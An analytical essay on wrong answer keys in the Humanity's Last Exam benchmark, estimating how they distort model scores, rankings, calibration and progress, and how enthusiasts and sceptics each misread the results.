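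Artificial Analysis now uses Diamond, a corrected version of the exam, for 10% of its overall rating of models. The company used to leave out the image questions, but it now marks every model on all 1,000 questions. A model that can't take images receives only the text of the 272 image questions, so it can't score above 73% unless it guesses some of them correctly or can answer them from the text alone.

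In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on Diamond in Artificial Analysis's tests. Artificial Analysis lists the earlier Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on the text-only subset of the original exam, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. The 13-point gap between the two Opus scores is partly due to the better answer key, but also to the newer model, a different mix of subjects and the added images. Separating these effects would require running one model on both exams under the same conditions.

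HLE-Verified offers a rough guide to the size of the first effect. Correction added about 8 points for the strongest models in that test. If Opus 5 gained as much, it would reach about 63%, and the remaining 5 points would come from everything else. This assumes that the organisers fixed about as many errors as Alibaba's team did, which is only a guess.

Diamond also has a wider margin of error because it has fewer questions. For a score of 68%, the margin is about 2.9 points either way, and it is about four points on the reasoning half or the knowledge half alone. Two models that score 68% and 66% therefore can't be distinguished, even if the answer key has no errors.

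Diamond could also be used to check HLE-Verified, since both are public and must share several hundred questions. Where the organisers and Alibaba's team independently corrected a key to the same answer, the correction is probably right. Specialists could review the short list of questions where the two sides reached different answers or only one changed the key.

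## What wrong answers in the key do to a score

Most published HLE scores, including the 74.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2, come from the uncorrected set of 2,500 questions. A short formula can use such a score to estimate how often the model correctly answers the questions whose keys are right. The formula also needs two numbers that nobody has measured well: the share of questions with wrong keys, and how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

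### The formula

Take the organisers' expert disagreement rate of 15.4% as the error share. Then 385 of the 2,500 questions have wrong keys and 2,115 are sound. A model earns marks on the sound questions by answering correctly, and on the other 385 only by matching the key's mistake. So

S = (1 − e) × a + e × m

where S is the published score, a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, e is the error share and m is the match rate on wrong keys. A model that gets 60% of the sound questions right and matches 10% of the wrong keys scores 0.846 × 60 + 0.154 × 10, or 52.3%.

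Readers usually know S and want a, which takes one step of algebra:

a = (S − e × m) / (1 − e)

If a model never matches a wrong key, m is zero and a is S / (1 − e). The highest possible score is then 1 − e, or 84.6%, so a model that answered every sound question correctly would seem to have stopped improving.

The table applies the formula with m = 0 to some real scores and to a hypothetical score of 40%. The 5.2% column assumes that only chemistry and biology (about 18% of the exam) have wrong keys, at the 29% rate from FutureHouse's audit. The 26% column assumes that every question whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed had a wrong key.

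| Published score | a if e = 5.2% | a if e = 15.4% | a if e = 20% | a if e = 26% | Share of misses due to wrong keys (e = 15.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% (o1, January 2025) | 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 25.3% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 27% | 30% | 32% | 34% | 21% |
| 40% | 42% | 47% | 50% | 54% | 26% |
| 54.8% (organisers' leader, November 2026) | 58% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 34% |
| 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, with tools) | 78% | 88% | 93% | over 100% | 60% |

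Wrong keys hardly mattered in early 2025. Correcting for them raises o1's score only from 8% to 9%, too little to change how people judge it. The same correction adds more than 13 points to Fable 5.2's score. About 385 (60%) of the 645 questions it missed would have wrong keys, which would leave only 260 sound questions that it got wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on e. The organisers' figure of 15.4% comes from a small sample, and the plausible range is about 10% to 20%, which would put Fable 5.2's accuracy on sound questions between 82% and 93%. If the errors were confined to chemistry and biology, the highest possible score would be about 95% and Fable 5.2's accuracy on sound questions would be 78%. So whether the other subjects have many wrong keys matters more for the correction than the exact rate in chemistry and biology.

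An estimate of e can be far too low. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI, which runs the test, knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

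### How a model earns marks on a wrong key

The difficulty filter kept m close to zero at first because it blocked an exact-answer question whenever a filter model's answer matched the key, even if the key was wrong. Newer models weren't used in the filter, so their answers can match a wrong key.

Guessing accounts for a little of m. If about 24% of the wrong keys are on multiple-choice questions with five options, random guessing will match one in five of those, or about 5% of all wrong keys. Guessing should add less to m as models improve, because a model that picks the right option doesn't match a wrong key.

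Ambiguous questions probably contribute more. The key gives one of several defensible answers, and a model may choose the same one. If a third of the faulty questions have two reasonable readings, and a model picks the key's reading half the time, that alone gives an m of about 17%.

A model can also make the same mistake as the question's author. Zhai and colleagues corrected a database question about the smallest number of disk operations needed to join two tables when the program may not store intermediate results. The original solution overlooked that condition and filtered the tables before joining them. The correct answer is 465, but before the correction it would have been marked wrong, while a model that overlooked the same condition would have earned the mark.

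A model with tools can copy a leaked answer key or find the misleading source behind an error in the key, such as the web slide that seems to indicate that opened ampoules can be used for an hour.

The correction doesn't depend much on m. If e is 15.4%, each 10-point increase in m lowers the estimate of a by 1.8 points. At m = 20%, Fable 5.2's accuracy on sound questions would be 84% instead of 88%. The published score would overestimate a only if a model matched wrong keys more often than it answered sound questions correctly, which is hard to imagine without large-scale copying.

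### When a score is too high for the error estimate

A score can also be evidence about the key. If a model scores above 1 − e, either the estimate of e is too high or the model has matched some wrong answers in the key.

The 29% in The Decoder's headline covers only chemistry and biology, and it is probably too high for the whole exam. If 29% of all the keys were wrong, a model that matched none of the wrong ones could score at most 71%, but Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Even if it had been right on every question with a correct key, it would have needed to match 11% of the wrong keys. With a more believable 90% on those questions, it would have needed to match 36%, which is a lot of shared mistakes.

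If 26% of the keys were wrong and models never matched them, the highest possible score would be 74.0%, just below Fable 5.2's. This comparison is looser, because the 26% comes from the text-only subset and Fable 5.2 took the full exam. Still, it suggests that the questions in Alibaba's revised group are unlikely to all have had wrong keys that models never match.

The test is informative only when scores are high, because a model could score 50% whether 5% or 45% of the key's answers are wrong. Applying it to one subject at a time makes it more precise. If a model without tools scored 80% on the chemistry and biology questions FutureHouse audited, that would cast serious doubt on FutureHouse's estimate.

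The same check applies to FrontierMath. By Epoch AI's count, models had together solved 57% of the problems before the June 2026 update. If that count and the 42% with errors refer to roughly the same set, and no model had matched a faulty key, then only 1% of the problems would have been sound and unsolved. Epoch AI had judged 20% to be out of reach of the models of the time. So many of the errors must have been faults, such as loose wording, that still let a model give the expected answer, or else models were matching wrong keys.

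Answers to individual questions are a better guide than total scores because they can show which keys to check. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of MMLU, the older multiple-choice test, by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 of its questions. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases. The 63 wrong keys amount to 1.2% of the questions tested, but this is a minimum because the method cannot detect wrong keys that match the models' answers and so raise their scores.

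### Checking the formula on HLE-Verified

If only the revised questions changed in the corrected exam by Zhai and colleagues, each model's gain on the full set should equal its gain on the revised questions multiplied by their share of the set. The reported gains fit this, implying a share of 26% for five of the seven models. The table's figures for the other two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, imply different shares, but the gains quoted in the paper's text imply 27% and 26%, so the table probably contains errors for those two models.

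Assuming that m is zero gives a much worse estimate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the original text-only questions, and dividing by 0.74 gives 54.6%, but its score on the corrected exam was 48.2%. The estimate is too high because Gemini had already earned marks on 19% of the questions that the team later revised. Putting m = 19% into the formula gives 48%.

The seven models scored between 8% and 20% on those questions before the repairs. One explanation is that they gave the same wrong answers as the key. The other is that the key was already right for some of the questions, and a reviewer either reworded the question or replaced the correct answer, as may have happened with the question about speculative decoding.

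If models had earned marks only on a fixed group of questions with good keys, each model's score before the repairs would be roughly the same fraction of its score afterwards. But the fraction was a sixth for DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 7.9% to 47.5%, and two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 20.0% to 50.2%. Suppose that a sixth of the revised questions had good keys from the start, and that DeepSeek never matched a wrong one. Then Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro would have matched the wrong key on 13% or 14% of the rest. This calculation is rough, because stronger models may do better on the questions that always had good keys, but an m between 0 and 20% is a reasonable assumption for these models working alone.

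The formula was less accurate for weaker models. It gives 24% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the model scored 29.0% on the corrected exam, because *a* is accuracy on questions that were already sound and the repaired questions were easier. The formula therefore estimates a model's accuracy on the sound questions in HLE. This estimate can be several points lower than the model's score on an exam with every error fixed, particularly for a weak model.

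### Gaps, rankings and growth

When m is near zero, wrong keys multiply every gap between models by 1 − e. Two models that get 65% and 60% of the sound questions right will score 55.0% and 50.8%, so a five-point lead becomes 4.2 points. The ratio between the scores and the order of the models stay the same.

Removing wrong keys should widen the gaps between models, but in HLE-Verified the overall gaps narrowed after the correction. On the questions the team had not revised, Gemini 3 Pro did widen its lead over Grok 4.1 Fast, to about 24 points from 20.5 on the original exam. On the repaired questions it led by only six points, because many of them were easy enough for both models. Including these questions brought its overall lead down to 19.2 points.

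For a ranking to flip, the weaker model must match wrong keys more often than the stronger one. The difference between two published scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − e) × (a₁ − a₂) + e × (m₁ − m₂)

With e at 15.4%, a weaker model can overtake a stronger one only if its advantage in m is at least 5.5 times the stronger model's lead on sound questions. A model with 60% on sound questions and an m of 5% scores 51.5%, while a rival with 58% and an m of 20% scores 52.1%. A 15-point difference in m is more likely between a model that can search the web and one that can't, or between models whose developers differ in how carefully they block leaked answers, than between two models working alone. So reversals should be rare except among models within two or three points of each other, whose order is already doubtful because of the ordinary margin of error.

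The effect on composite ratings is smaller still. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's overall rating, in which Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 in October 2026. Even if HLE-Diamond had as many wrong keys as the original exam, raising m by 10 points would add about 1.5 points to a model's exam score and 0.15 to its rating.

Gains over time follow the same rule as gaps. The organisers' best published score rose from 8.0% to 54.8% between January 2025 and November 2026, a gain of 46.8 points. With e at 15.4% and m at zero, the gain on sound questions was 55 points. The final score is then nearly seven times the first in both cases, so the wrong keys don't affect progress expressed as a multiple. If m rose from zero to 20% over the same period, about three of the 46.8 points came from answers that matched wrong keys, and the gain on sound questions was still larger than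 the published gain.

Wrong keys distort the measurement of progress most when people count the questions a model still misses. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% on sound questions, which halves its mistakes on them. Its published score rises from 67.7% to 76.1%, but its total misses fall by only about a quarter, because the 15.4% of questions with wrong keys still count as misses.

Wrong keys also affect estimates of how much tools help. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview and Grok 4 each gained about 18% of the points they had missed without them, but neither could earn credit for a correct answer where the key was wrong. Excluding 15.4 percentage points of wrong-key questions from each model's missed points raises the figure to 28% for Mythos Preview but only 22% for Grok 4.

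### When the errors cluster in some subjects

The calculations so far assume that wrong keys are spread evenly across the exam. Zhai and colleagues warn that errors concentrated in one field can favour some families of models over others. For example, a model that is unusually good at biology loses more marks than its rivals if biology has the most wrong keys.

Wrong answers in the key reduce a model's lead on the whole exam only modestly. In the extreme case where 29% of chemistry and biology keys are wrong and all other keys are right, a model that is 20 points better than another on sound chemistry and biology questions loses about one point of its overall lead (0.18 × 0.29 × 20). Errors in mathematics could have a larger effect because it is 41% of the exam. If 27% of its keys are wrong, as the Alibaba recheck roughly estimates, they would reduce the overall lead of a model with a 20-point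 advantage in mathematics by about 2.2 points.

Wrong keys distort comparisons between subjects much more. If a model scores 50% in both biology and history, but 29% of the biology keys and 15% of the history keys are wrong, it gets about 70% of the biology questions with correct keys right and 59% of the history ones. Anyone who uses HLE to decide whether a model is better at one science than another needs an error rate for each, and the audits provide only rough ones.

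The seven models' results on HLE-Verified confirm that wrong keys affected some subjects more than others. Scores on the revised questions rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, where they had been especially low, and least in chemistry and computer science. The small gain in chemistry counts against combining it with biology, as FutureHouse's headline figure does. However, the breakdown covers only questions that the team could repair, so it can't show which subject has the largest share of wrong keys.

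### Why calibration error goes up

Wrong keys lower the share of a model's answers that the judge marks correct but do not change its stated confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated model will appear overconfident. When such a model states 90% confidence, it gets 90% of the sound questions right, but with e at 15.4% and m at zero, the judge marks only 76% of its answers correct. When it states 50%, the judge marks 42% correct. If half its answers fall in each group, its calibration error is 11%, all of it caused by wrong keys.

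If a model is already overconfident, wrong keys widen the gap by roughly e × a, the same number of points they take off its score. For o1 in January 2025, that was about 1.5 points of a calibration error above 70%. Wrong keys were far too small a factor to explain the early models' overconfidence, so Phan and colleagues were right to treat it as real. The effect has grown as scores have risen. The current leader on the organisers' board has a calibration error of 39%, and around 10 points of that could come from wrong keys. For the model in second place, it could be eight or nine points out of 20.

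HLE-Verified supports this part of the arithmetic too. If a model states the same confidence before and after a correction, its calibration error should fall by about as many points as its accuracy rises. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 10 points and its calibration error fell nine. For all seven models, the two changes were within 1.5 points of each other.

Wrong keys can also make an underconfident model look well calibrated. A model that claims 50% confidence on a group of questions but gets 59% of the sound ones right is underconfident. The judge will mark about 50% of its answers correct, so its calibration will look perfect. A developer who used HLE to tune a model's stated confidence would train it to be underconfident.

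## How enthusiasts and sceptics read the scores, and where the errors hurt each

People who think AI is improving very fast and people who doubt it have both cited HLE since the week of its release. Errors in the answer key weaken the enthusiasts' reading most when someone uses a score to make a claim about experts, and the sceptics' reading most when someone uses a missed question to make a claim about what models can't do.

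### The enthusiasts' case

In January 2025 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, gave readers a new reason to be nervous about AI: some very clever people were struggling to write tests it couldn't pass. His column, reprinted as The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), was more about the tests than about any one score. If models keep passing hard exams, it matters little whether one scores 8% or 13% on the newest.

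A few weeks later, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that reads web pages for up to half an hour before answering, scored 26.6%. Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, wrote that HLE "could be saturated within the next 12 months". McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, reported the forecast and described the score as nearly triple the previous leaders' roughly 9%.

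That comparison mixed test conditions, because deep research had web access and the previous leaders did not. Deep research ran on o3, which later scored 20.3% without search, so the better model explains roughly 11 of the extra points and search about 6. Downing's timing was also off. When the forecast expired on 12 February 2026, the best score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The forecast looks better now, because nine months later Claude Fable 5.2 had 74.2% with tools, not far below the 85% or so that a model can reach if it never matches a wrong answer key.

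Elon Musk made the boldest claims when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Engadget quotes him calling the model "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", and R&D World quotes his stronger claim that on academic questions it was "better than Ph.D. level in every subject, no exceptions". HLE was among the tests xAI showed. Musk also suggested that Grok might discover new technologies by the end of 2025 and possibly new physics by the end of 2026, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. When that article appeared, Grok 4's scores came from xAI itself and were not yet on the organisers' leaderboard.

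Enthusiasts have a better argument in the long-run trend than in any single launch. On the organisers' leaderboard, with one judge and no tools, the best score rose from 8% to about 55% in 22 months. The audits then strengthened the argument, because models usually lose marks they have earned when the answer key is wrong. By 2026, an economist who had written one of the accepted questions thought AI was getting close to passing. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, the economist suggests next asking models questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how to cure cancer.

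### Why a score is not a comparison with experts

Nobody seems to have properly measured how people with doctorates would score on HLE, so Musk's claim is hard to check. Phan and colleagues reported results for models only. Live Science says that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but it gives no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the audits. If 18% of the biology and chemistry keys are wrong, an expert who got every sound question right would score about 82% in those subjects. To reach 90%, the expert would have to give the same wrong answers as the key on many of the flawed questions.

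McKenna reports that Hendrycks also offered a threshold, saying that once models score over 50%, humans have met their match in this regard. No human data supports this threshold, and errors in the answer key make it harder to apply. A model that gets 50% of the sound questions right and matches none of the wrong keys scores about 42%, so it is unclear whether it has crossed the threshold.

People often treat a gain of a few points as progress without asking which key produced each score, and wrong keys also make that unreliable. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the score on the original text-only questions by 9 points, while correcting the exam raised Opus 4.5's score by 8.8 points. A reader who compares an HLE score with one from a corrected version could easily mistake better questions for a better model. When the questions and key are the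 same, a gain of nine points is real, though a gain of two may still be noise.

The organisers say a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, which is a narrower claim than the enthusiasts make. In *Nature* they wrote that such a score would not alone suggest artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities. They also wrote that HLE should hasten the move to tests of more open-ended abilities. In the 2025 preprint they had already described HLE as far from the last benchmark for AI.

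A Live Science headline says that acing the exam "might point to the first signs of AGI". The article itself quotes a more cautious view from Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware who wrote one of the questions. He calls a good score necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" is too strong if it means a score near 100%, because the answer key contains errors and no machine that answered honestly, however intelligent, could score that high.

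### The sceptics' first argument: a wide gap

Until early 2026 most sceptics argued from low scores. The organisers had invited this reading in the abstract of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which describes "a marked gap" between models and the expert human frontier. Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist who contributed 73 of the public questions, the second most of any author, made a stronger claim in Texas A&M's *Don't Panic*, published in February 2026. Nguyen called HLE one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence and said that the gap "remains wide". According to the same article, the best models had already reached 40% to 50%.

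The wrong keys do real damage to this argument, and the damage grows as scores rise. They hardly mattered in January 2025, when every score was below 10%. By February 2026, the best score was 48.4%, which left the model about 52 points short. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answered correctly could not have earned up to 15 of those points, so errors in the key could explain nearly a third of the gap. Some of the misses that Nguyen attributed to the limits of AI's knowledge were caused by mistakes Nguyen's co-authors made in the key.

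The difficulty filter was the bigger problem for the early version. It ensured that the models of 2024 would do badly, and the *Nature* paper describes their low scores as "partially by design". A person tested only on questions they got wrong last week would also score badly. The filter is a fair way to find questions that separate future models, but the resulting scores are weak evidence of how far the tested models were from experts on ordinary expert questions.

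HLE compares one model with nearly a thousand specialists, each answering only the questions they wrote. By that standard, every individual human is also far behind. A commenter on the biology blog Sandwalk (2026), responding to a sceptical post about the *Nature* paper, pointed out that no normal person could do well on the exam, even with the internet, unless that meant being able to phone any expert for help.

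### The sceptics' second argument: high scores mean little

As scores rose, sceptics put less emphasis on models failing the exam and more on what the rising scores show. Riemer and Peter (2026) make both arguments in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Their title reports failure, but they also say that rising scores do not show models approaching human intelligence. They think the models have simply got better at the kinds of questions the exam contains.

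They reason that the bar exam works for people because the understanding a candidate needs to pass it carries over to legal practice. A language model that passes has shown that it can produce correct-looking answers, but not that it can counsel a nervous client. They also say that developers "are essentially cramming for the exam". They consider HLE almost useless for choosing a model for writing or customer service, and recommend testing models on your own tasks instead. That advice is sound whatever one thinks about machine intelligence, and more so because HLE's questions lean heavily towards mathematics.

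Others criticised the questions. Science 2.0 called items such as Biblical Hebrew pronunciation "just obscure challenges" and added that tests do not measure intelligence. Sandle (June 2026) warned in *AI has passed the test but not the exam* against treating good test results as a sign of human-level cognition.

The exam contains trivia by design. The organisers' guidelines allowed questions on "precise historical details, trivia and local customs". Live Science prints one that asks for the maternal great-grandfather of Jason, the Greek hero. It shows how trivia and faulty keys can overlap, because ancient writers disagree about who Jason's mother was. Apollodorus makes her a daughter of Autolycus, whose father was the god Hermes. In Apollonius's *Argonautica* she is the granddaughter of King Minyas. So at least two answers are defensible, and a model can lose the mark despite perfect recall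 of the myths, or gain it because its training data contained only one version.

But the trivia complaint covers only part of the exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and a model can't answer a question about the dimension of a space of differential forms by remembering an obscure fact. A sceptic could rightly say that nobody needs an AI to know Jason's family tree, but that wouldn't explain the rise in mathematics scores.

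Faulty questions explain even less of the rise. Since 15.4% of the keys are wrong, they could account for at most 15.4 points of it, and only if a model went from matching none of the wrong keys to matching all of them. Scores rose 66 points from o1's 8.0% to Fable 5.2's 74.2%, so at least 50 points would remain even then. Counting only models working alone, at least 31 of the 47 points would remain. The real effect is much smaller, since the results on HLE-Verified suggest that models working alone match fewer than one in five wrong keys.

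Leaks are a more plausible explanation for the rising scores, since a model with search can copy the answer key. But their measured effects range from half a point to about four points, and blocking has improved since then. A sceptic who attributes most of the 47-point rise in scores without tools to leaks has to believe that models memorised more than a thousand answers but not the rest of the same public file.

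So the second argument does not explain why scores rose. It is stronger as an account of what the scores are worth, and that disagreement comes down to a few questions that evidence can address.

### Whether the errors are random

If answer-key errors were spread randomly across questions, and no model ever matched a wrong key, enthusiasts could correct every score by dividing it by the share of questions with correct keys, and keep interpreting the scores as they do now.

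The difficulty filter let in easy questions with wrong answer keys, so the errors were not spread randomly across the questions. Early models such as o1 and GPT-4o could often answer these easy questions but lost marks on them, which affects estimates of how fast models have improved.

Suppose every wrong key were repaired, and o1 then got 40% of the repaired questions right while the current leader, working alone, got 55%. (The weakest model in Zhai and colleagues' test got 43% on the revised questions, so 40% is a cautious guess for an older model.) With 15.4% of the keys repaired, o1 would rise from 8% to about 14%, and the leader from 54.8% to about 63%. The gain would still be 49 points, slightly more than the published one, but the leader's score would be four and a half times o1's instead of nearly seven times. Part of the sevenfold increase would therefore come from the filter.

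Errors that raise a model's score would matter more, and developers already have the data to look for them. For each question with a corrected key, a developer could check whether newer models gave the old wrong answer more often than older ones did. If they did, the newer models had picked up the question writers' mistakes from somewhere, most likely the public file. If the rate had stayed flat, that would support the enthusiasts' reading. Mathematics questions may avoid the argument, since a question writer could supply a proof that a computer can check, and nobody would need to trust the key.

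### Whether the gains come from knowledge or lookup

Riemer and Peter do not separate the several things "cramming" can mean. A model could memorise HLE's answers, practise on similar questions, or learn more mathematics and biology. Only memorising the answers is cheating, since the other two are roughly what students do. The dispute is over whether practice and study have the same effect on a model as on a student.

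The *Nature* paper contains a small piece of evidence against plain memorising. The organisers list models that came out after the benchmark's release separately, because their builders had access to the questions. One of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 7.8%, no better than o1, so access alone was evidently not enough to raise a score. But this is only one model, and its maker may have kept the questions out of training, so the result doesn't rule out memorising by the others.

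The organisers also found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. If models were mostly recalling stored answers, longer attempts would have little reason to succeed more often. But this is weaker evidence against recall than it looks, because the length of an answer depends on the question. A model may write a lot about problems it can make progress on and stop quickly on others, such as a question about bird tendons.

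Scores on the organisers' private questions would be better evidence, but until somebody publishes them both sides can imagine the ones they prefer.

When models can use tools, the test partly measures their ability to look things up. An agent that reads twenty papers and finds the right anatomical description has done something useful, and a sceptic who dismisses this as mere lookup would have to dismiss a doctoral student's library research too. Sceptics do have a point about comparisons, because people often quote with-tools scores as measures of what the model knows rather than what the system can find out.

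### Whether exam answers predict research ability

On this point the organisers agree with the sceptics, at least about HLE alone. Riemer and Peter quote Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who says the essence of humanity is "our ability to evolve and tackle previously unimaginable questions". An exam with a fixed answer key cannot test that ability, because someone must already know the answers.

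By late 2026, however, there was evidence from outside exams about models' ability to do research. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, with results on 372 problems that mathematicians had left open. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model got results on about one in eleven. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. Of the results, 78 were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, and most of the rest were general proofs.

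This evidence needs no answer key. Many of the papers come with code for Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. That check doesn't depend on a reviewer's five-minute judgment or an author's rebuttal. The model also couldn't have looked up the answers, because the problems were unsolved.

Lean has a weakness similar to a badly worded exam question. The program confirms that the code proves the theorem stated in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use the program, explains which tests a reader should run. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, the project counts 290 results with Lean code, of which about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem.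 One of these papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. For the other 250 or so results, the code does address the main theorem.

Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error and repaired 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. By contrast, a dropped minus sign in an HLE key could go unnoticed for a year, because a question with a wrong key looks like a hard one.

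The claim that models only get better at the test in front of them is no longer tenable for mathematics, but this does not by itself show that HLE predicts research ability. OpenAI's model was unreleased, and the papers do not give its HLE score. The closest pairing of an HLE score with research results comes from Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2% with tools. Anthropic reports that, in testing before release, Fable and its twin Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Musk's date for new physics was therefore not a bad guess, though the model came from a competitor.

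HLE scores and research results have both risen over two years, as has nearly everything else about these models. Two quantities that both rise over time will look related whether or not one predicts the other. A proper test would compare ten or twenty models released in the same few months to see whether those with higher HLE scores also solve more open problems. If a model at 45% solved as many as one at 55%, the exam would be a poor guide to research, even though scores and research results had both risen over time.

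### Failing easy questions

Sceptics have newer evidence that also avoids disputed keys. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that almost anyone can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A wrong key would be easy to spot because almost anyone could check it.

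The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried each question several times. The researchers could therefore distinguish whether a model can do a task at all from whether it does it every time, which HLE does not. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, so they made at least one error on about 19 of the 136 families. For the weakest of the 18 models, the best-case and consistent scores were 80 points apart.

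HLE scores don't show how reliably a model handles simple steps, which may matter more for practical use than another ten points on the exam. If a job has 20 simple steps and a model gets each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it will finish the job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

The work by Kelly and colleagues is weaker support for the broader claim that models don't understand anything. About 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Such failures are a real limitation, but not obviously a lack of intelligence. Kelly and colleagues also included a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd. As with HLE, this selection makes models look worse than they would on easy questions in general.

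### Judging evidence by whether it suits you

The evidence is mixed enough that each side can find support for its view. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's view at face value while looking hard for flaws in evidence that doesn't.

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1979 with supporters and opponents of the death penalty. According to the review *Knowledge through social networks* (2024), each participant read two research articles that the experimenters had made up, one finding that capital punishment deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Both groups reported ending up more convinced of what they had believed at the start.

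Later work has supported biased assimilation much better than the other half of this. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies on two controversial issues and found that the bias was substantial. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014) reported an experiment in which people rated the quality of neuroscience in a news article partly by whether its conclusion suited their opinion of the death penalty. The effect was modest, explaining about 6% of the variation in ratings.

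The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has less support. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. The 1979 experiment asked people how their views had changed instead of measuring their views before and after. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2014), later researchers who did measure them found no divergence and, if anything, a slight convergence. So people who argue about HLE will probably judge the audits unfairly, but reading the audits won't necessarily make their views more extreme.

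Some of this scepticism is also reasonable. If someone told you that 29% of the answers in a primary-school arithmetic book were wrong, you'd doubt the person before the book. But people go wrong when they decide how closely to check a claim by its conclusion rather than its method.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested ways to reduce bias in how people judge evidence. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little. Having them ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result worked better. Readers of the HLE audits can easily ask themselves the same question.

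When the answer key is contradicted, as FutureHouse found for 29% of the answers it audited, the error mostly takes marks from models that answer correctly. The 29% would support a sceptic's claim that high scores mean nothing only if it measured how often models got credit for wrong answers. A sceptic who accepts the audit also has to accept that models are more accurate on the sound questions than their overall scores suggest. The same sceptic can't treat the scores of early 2025 as a clean measurement of the gap between models and human experts, because those scores came from the same key.

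Enthusiasts apply a double standard to HLE-Verified, a recheck that raised every model's score by 8 to 11 points. If a similar recheck had lowered every score by that much, and its reviewers could see corrections proposed by known critics of AI, enthusiasts would have asked for a blind test and complained that the original authors had no chance to reply. Both objections apply equally to HLE-Verified, whose reviewers could see corrections proposed by language models. Enthusiasts can also be inconsistent about the share of errors in HLE. A low share helps them defend it as a serious exam, while a high share helps them justify correcting scores upwards, so they may be tempted to cite 15% in one conversation and 29% in the next.

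The organisers are open to criticism too. They report that experts disputed 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and say that the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Leaving out lone objections is sensible, but it can only lower the figure, and the organisers had a reason to prefer a lower one. They might not have bothered to explain why one reviewer isn't enough if counting lone objections had given 5%.

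None of this shows which side is right about AI, and a biased person can still be correct. But it suggests that in the next audit, critics and defenders should agree on the sample, the reviewers and the definition of a wrong key before anyone calculates how the corrections change the scores. That way, nobody judging a key would know whose case it helped.
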